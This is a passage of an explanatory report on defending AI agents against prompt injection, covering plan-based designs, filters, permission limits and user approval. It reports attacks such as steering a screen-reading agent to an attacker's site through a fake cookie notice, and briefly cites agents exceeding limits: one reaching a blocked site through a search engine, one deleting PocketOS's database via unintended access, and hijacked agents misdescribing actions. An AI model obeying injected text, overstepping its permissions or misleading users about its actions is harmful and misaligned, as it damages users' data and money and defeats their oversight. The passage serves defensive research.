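Filters preserve more utility but don't guarantee security. In *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), CaMeL cut attack success on newly generated cases from 17.5% to 2.5% and left utility at 27.5%. PromptArmor, a filter, cut attack success to 7.5% and left utility at 90%. A company might reasonably choose the filter for low-risk work, but an attacker who adapts to it could succeed much more than 7.5% of the time.

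### Attacks that stay within the plan

An attacker who can't add an action to an agent's plan may still misuse one that is already there. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, call this branch steering. They adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen, whose plans have to allow for many possible situations. One routine step is to close a website's cookie notice. When the researchers put a fake notice inside an advertisement, the model that reads the screen pointed to the wrong button and the agent opened the attacker's site, even though every action it took was in the plan.

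The team tried comparing the screen with the page's underlying code and having a second model confirm each choice. Attacks got past both, and tightening the checks made them interfere with legitimate work more often.

A better planner may not help here. Plans for AgentDojo tasks averaged 3.7 branches, while the team's plans for computer use averaged 39.7, about half of which were fallbacks that a given run never needed. These fallbacks let the agent handle surprises, but each is also a permitted path that an attacker might steer it down. The attacker can still choose only among paths the planner wrote, which rules out many of the most harmful goals.

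Fixed plans also do little about false information. CapLite doesn't check the text of a message or the agent's final answer. One of AgentDojo's attacker goals is to get a certain sentence into that answer, and Xu and colleagues left this goal out of their success rate because CapLite can't prevent it.

### Limits on what the agent may do

Permission limits reduce the damage from attacks that get through. *CELLMATE* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) cites a warning by Willison about agents that combine three things: access to private data, exposure to outside text and a way to send information out. An attacker who plants an instruction in the outside text needs all three to steal data, so removing any one of them prevents the theft.

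The usual advice is to deny each agent at least one of three abilities: reading content from strangers, accessing private data, and sending information out. A company could let one agent read strangers' emails without access to its files, and let another work on the files without reading anything from outside. Removing one ability stops data theft, but an agent that can't send anything out can still be tricked into deleting files. Many useful agents also need all three abilities. An email assistant has to read messages from strangers, look things up in private mail and send replies.

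Meng and colleagues proposed finer limits for agents that use a browser. Their software checks the requests that the browser sends to websites against rules, such as a $50 limit on purchases. Rules about clicks would be nearly useless, because the same click can open a message or delete it, but each important click sends a request that shows what the action will do. The software blocked the WASP attacks they tested and added 7% to 15% to task time.

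A skilled agent can find a way around a poorly designed limit. In an early experiment, Meng and colleagues blocked an agent from going directly to a website, but it got there through a search engine. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database had also found access that nobody meant to give it. Limits work best when they apply to the final action, regardless of how the agent reaches it.

Even a well-enforced limit doesn't show whether the user or an attacker wanted an action. An agent allowed to spend up to $50 per purchase could still buy something for an attacker at $49, and could do so 20 times unless its total spending is also limited. Someone must also choose the right rules for each task. Language models did this with over 94% accuracy in Meng and colleagues' tests, so some tasks could still run with the wrong permissions.

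In the earlier example, expected harm per injection rose from $30 with the older agent to $72 with the newer one because a completed attack did $2,000 of harm instead of $500. If permissions had kept that harm at $500, the newer agent's attack success rate of 3.6% would have brought expected harm down to 3.6% × $500 = $18. An owner who raises the limit to $2,000 because the new agent seems reliable loses this benefit.

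### Asking the user first

An agent can also ask its user to approve risky actions. Approval lowers *c* because it can stop an attack that the agent has already begun to follow. It can also restore some of the flexibility lost in stricter designs. With *Untrusted Content Masking*, agents recovered all of their lost utility on a copy of GitLab when users could approve the release of hidden text. CapLite asks for confirmation when it finds a necessary detail, such as a recipient, only in a tool result. Nobody answered these requests in the tests, and the unanswered requests contributed to 8% to 12% of the failures on ordinary tasks.

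Requiring users to approve an agent's actions works only if they read the requests. Someone who has accepted hundreds of harmless requests may accept the next one without looking, a problem known as approval fatigue. If a user's chance of catching a malicious request falls from 90% to 30%, the share that gets through rises from 10% to 70%.

Greater capability could make user approval a weaker safeguard. Users have less reason to check a reliable agent, and as agents take on more technical work, users may not understand the actions they are asked to approve. A hijacked agent may also describe its action misleadingly, as some did in Gray Swan's Arena, so it is safer for ordinary software to show the user the actual recipient, amount or command. Asking for approval only when an action is costly or hard to undo would also leave users with fewer requests to read.
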